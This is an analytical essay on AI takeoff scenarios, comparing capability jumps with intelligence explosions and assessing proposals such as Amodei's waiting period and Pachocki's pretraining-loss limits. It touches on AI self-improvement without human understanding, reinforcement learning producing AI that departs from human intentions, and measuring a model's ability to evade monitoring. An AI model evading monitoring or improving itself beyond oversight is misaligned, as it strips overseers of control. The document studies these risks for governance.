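How many existing safety methods would still work after a jump depends on what caused it. leogao distinguishes new kinds of machine thinking from cases where more of the same kind crosses a threshold. In the threshold case, some safety methods would break, but others might rely on features of the system that hadn't changed. A new kind of thinking could come from an old idea that suddenly works with more computing power. Many groups might be ready to try it, but nobody would have studied its safety, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the many failed ideas would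 work.

An explosion can give plenty of warning and still leave too little time to respond. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats METR's report on Anthropic as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. In many of the scenarios he considers, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. But he thinks most people doing nontechnical AI safety work have plans that are unlikely to pay off that soon. If he is right, better forecasts would help less than measures that companies and governments could use at short notice.

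### Concentration of power

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that a discontinuity would make it very likely that a single project controls HLMI at first, because one project would presumably reach it before the others. An intelligence explosion would not directly have this effect, since progress could accelerate evenly everywhere, with no project pulling ahead.

An explosion can still favour the leaders indirectly. Martin and Eth consider several ways this could happen:

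- Leaders may invent improvements faster than followers can imitate them.
- Projects may keep more secrets, because using an innovation to build better AI becomes more profitable than selling it.
- Leaders may buy up or eliminate their rivals, especially if they are racing.
- AI development may speed up much more than the rest of society, which would then struggle to respond before the leaders' advantage had grown.

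A jump gives the leading developer a large lead that may be temporary, while an explosion turns a small lead into a large one. The table of testing gaps also applies to two developers who follow the same path three months apart. In the jump-only world, the leader's AI is 19 times as capable as its rival's for three months, until the rival makes the same jump and the ratio falls back to 1.2. In the explosion-only world, the ratio starts at 1.2 and keeps growing.

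A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used those three months to take over its rivals or acquire far more hardware. Martin and Eth expect leads to grow if HLMI benefits greatly from extra hardware, because the leader can reinvest its profits in more chips.

Followers have to copy the leader faster and faster to prevent an explosion from concentrating power. Suppose a follower wants the leader's AI never to be more than half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable as its own. Under the explosion-only law, the follower can be at most five and a half months behind when its own AI reaches HLMI, six weeks behind at A = 16, and ten days behind at A = 256. Copying that always takes three months would be fast enough at HLMI but too slow by A = 16. AI could help followers copy faster, but secrecy would make this harder.

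*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. This danger may be greater with an explosion than with a jump, because rivals can see an explosion coming and would have more time to act on their fears, though also more time to negotiate. With a jump, they would have little reason to act until one side already had the advantage.

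MTAIR's model covers how many comparably powerful systems there will be, not how many people will control them. If five companies had equally capable AI, the model could classify HLMI as distributed even though a few executives made all the important decisions. Pachocki worries about this kind of concentration because a few people operating a large computer will be able to do what used to take thousands of experts. That could happen in any of the four combinations. The model separately covers a government-led project that gathers most of the world's research effort, which could concentrate HLMI without a jump or an explosion.

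### Economic growth

In MTAIR, economic growth depends directly on whether there is an explosion, but not on whether there is a jump. Martin and Eth assume that if AI capability explodes, economic growth also becomes roughly hyperbolic, with ever-shorter doubling times until it approaches physical limits. Otherwise, they assume the economy moves to a new steady growth rate, as in Hanson's forecast.

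They estimate that rate by starting from the doubling time of days to weeks inferred from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. They expect faster growth if intelligence is easy to improve around HLMI, doesn't become much harder to improve beyond it, and has no upper limit nearby. They expect slower growth if these conditions don't hold.

Growth at a steady rate can still be extremely fast, so "no explosion" doesn't necessarily mean modest growth. An economy that doubled every three weeks would grow about 165,000-fold in a year, though that is hard to imagine when it has to build factories and dig mines. Two past transitions are also poor evidence for any particular rate.

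A jump without an explosion would raise output as businesses adopted the new system, but under MTAIR's rule it wouldn't make growth keep accelerating. If there is an explosion, a jump mainly affects what happens before growth is fastest. A smooth path allows time for complete doublings of output over a year or so, but after a jump, growth may be so fast that no slower doubling finishes first.

This all assumes that economic growth follows AI capability, and Martin and Eth acknowledge that it may not. Regulation, slow political processes and *cost disease* could lengthen the economy's doubling time or cause periods of stagnation even while AI progress accelerates. Cost disease occurs when industries whose productivity hardly rises become relatively more expensive and absorb a growing share of spending. In an extreme case, people always consume two kinds of goods in fixed proportions, and AI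 can expand production of only one. If supply of the other grows by 2% a year, the whole economy also grows by 2%, however capable AI becomes.

Disagreement about AI may come more from different views of how strongly AI progress affects economic growth than from different dates for human-level AI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about existential risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. They could accept an explosion in software and still expect ordinary economic growth for years. Growth statistics would then be a poor warning of either a jump or an explosion.

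| | Neither | Jump only | Explosion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and safety work | Many intermediate systems, with time to study them | Intermediate systems missing, but time to study later ones | Many intermediate systems, with less and less time for each | Intermediate systems missing, and little time afterwards |
| Concentration of power | Many projects, unless fixed costs are high | One project leads, perhaps only until others make the same jump | Many projects if imitation keeps up with invention, otherwise a few | One project leads and is likely to pull further ahead |
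| Economic growth, if it follows AI capability | New steady rate | One-off gain, then a new steady rate | Ever-shorter doublings, after some slower ones | Ever-shorter doublings, with few or no slower ones first |

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he proposed that a model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a wait that a government agency could extend substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding.

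The wait lengthens the feedback loop, so it addresses the explosion. Suppose a three-month wait applied to every improvement in the explosion-only world. The growth rate would then depend on the AI of three months earlier:

dA/dt = 0.693·A(t)·A(t − 0.25)^0.5

If growth stays at its old rate for the first three months, AI reaches A = 10 about three months later than it would without the wait, A = 100 five and a half months later, and A = 1,000 seven and a half months later. The delay grows because the wait slows every generation. The vertical asymptote also disappears, as it does with any minimum generation time. But growth keeps accelerating, and the delay is small compared with the years that safety research might need.

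Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which is much more detailed, are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used it to estimate the delays to automation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
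|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the two middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

These figures are uncertain, and their agreement is weak confirmation because they come from the same model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delay is less than half the 84 days that Häggström had already considered far too short.

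Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock object that his proposal wouldn't add that much time. Lifland also wants a longer wait, though he values Anthropic's 14-day experiment as practice. He generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027, whereas Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. Developers might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, depending on how regulators define the threshold.

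annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a design that would close this gap. The rule would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up. Developers would register every version with an auditor before the wait began and could use it only for safety testing until the wait ended.

That restriction would also help with a jump, while a wait on capabilities research alone would not. annawang's version gives developers time to discover that their old methods no longer work before anyone in the company relies on the new model. It doesn't prevent the jump, though, because developers may keep training during the wait. annawang allowed training partly because a ban would let unused algorithmic improvements accumulate, and developers would apply them all at once when the ban ended.

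Lifland's broader objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. The two disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs and whether an agreement is achievable.

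### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This differs from a waiting period, which restricts how soon a new model can be used for research.

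Such a limit works at any speed of progress. Suppose the companies agreed to stop when loss had fallen by another 0.05. They would take more than two years to get there at OpenAI's pace before 2026, and less than four months at the pace Cotra and Denain found after February 2026. In either case they would have to stop at the same level, whether a jump or a feedback loop had brought them there.

The loss limit works only if increases in capability show up in the loss, and gains from reinforcement learning don't. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

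Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already raised a similar objection to laws that relied on the scale of pretraining. He argued that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering. His suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits looks weaker after the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, but any rule based on pretraining alone would still not cover progress from reasoning.

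Kaplan raises two further problems, according to 凤凰网. Companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

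No one knows where to set the limit, either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. leogao notes that a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. If an AI gains a missing gear at a loss just above the agreed limit, the jump happens while every company is obeying the rule. Each company would also need a limit on its own scale, because losses at different companies aren't directly comparable.

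A limit could even create a jump. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the time to find better ways to train models. If the limit lasted two years and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the first training run after the limit could be nine times as efficient as the last run before it, even without more chips. This is the problem annawang wanted to avoid by allowing training to continue. The delay might still be worthwhile if companies reached the safety milestones in the meantime, but they would need to raise the limit in small steps.

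Kaplan therefore suggests tracking loss along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would reveal a jump that didn't show up in the loss, and measuring the research speedup would help reveal a strengthening feedback loop. He also thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

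*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends, among other measures, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The limit would apply to a jump as well as an explosion, but a jump could exceed it within a single training run. So auditors would have to test models repeatedly during training and have the power to stop a run.
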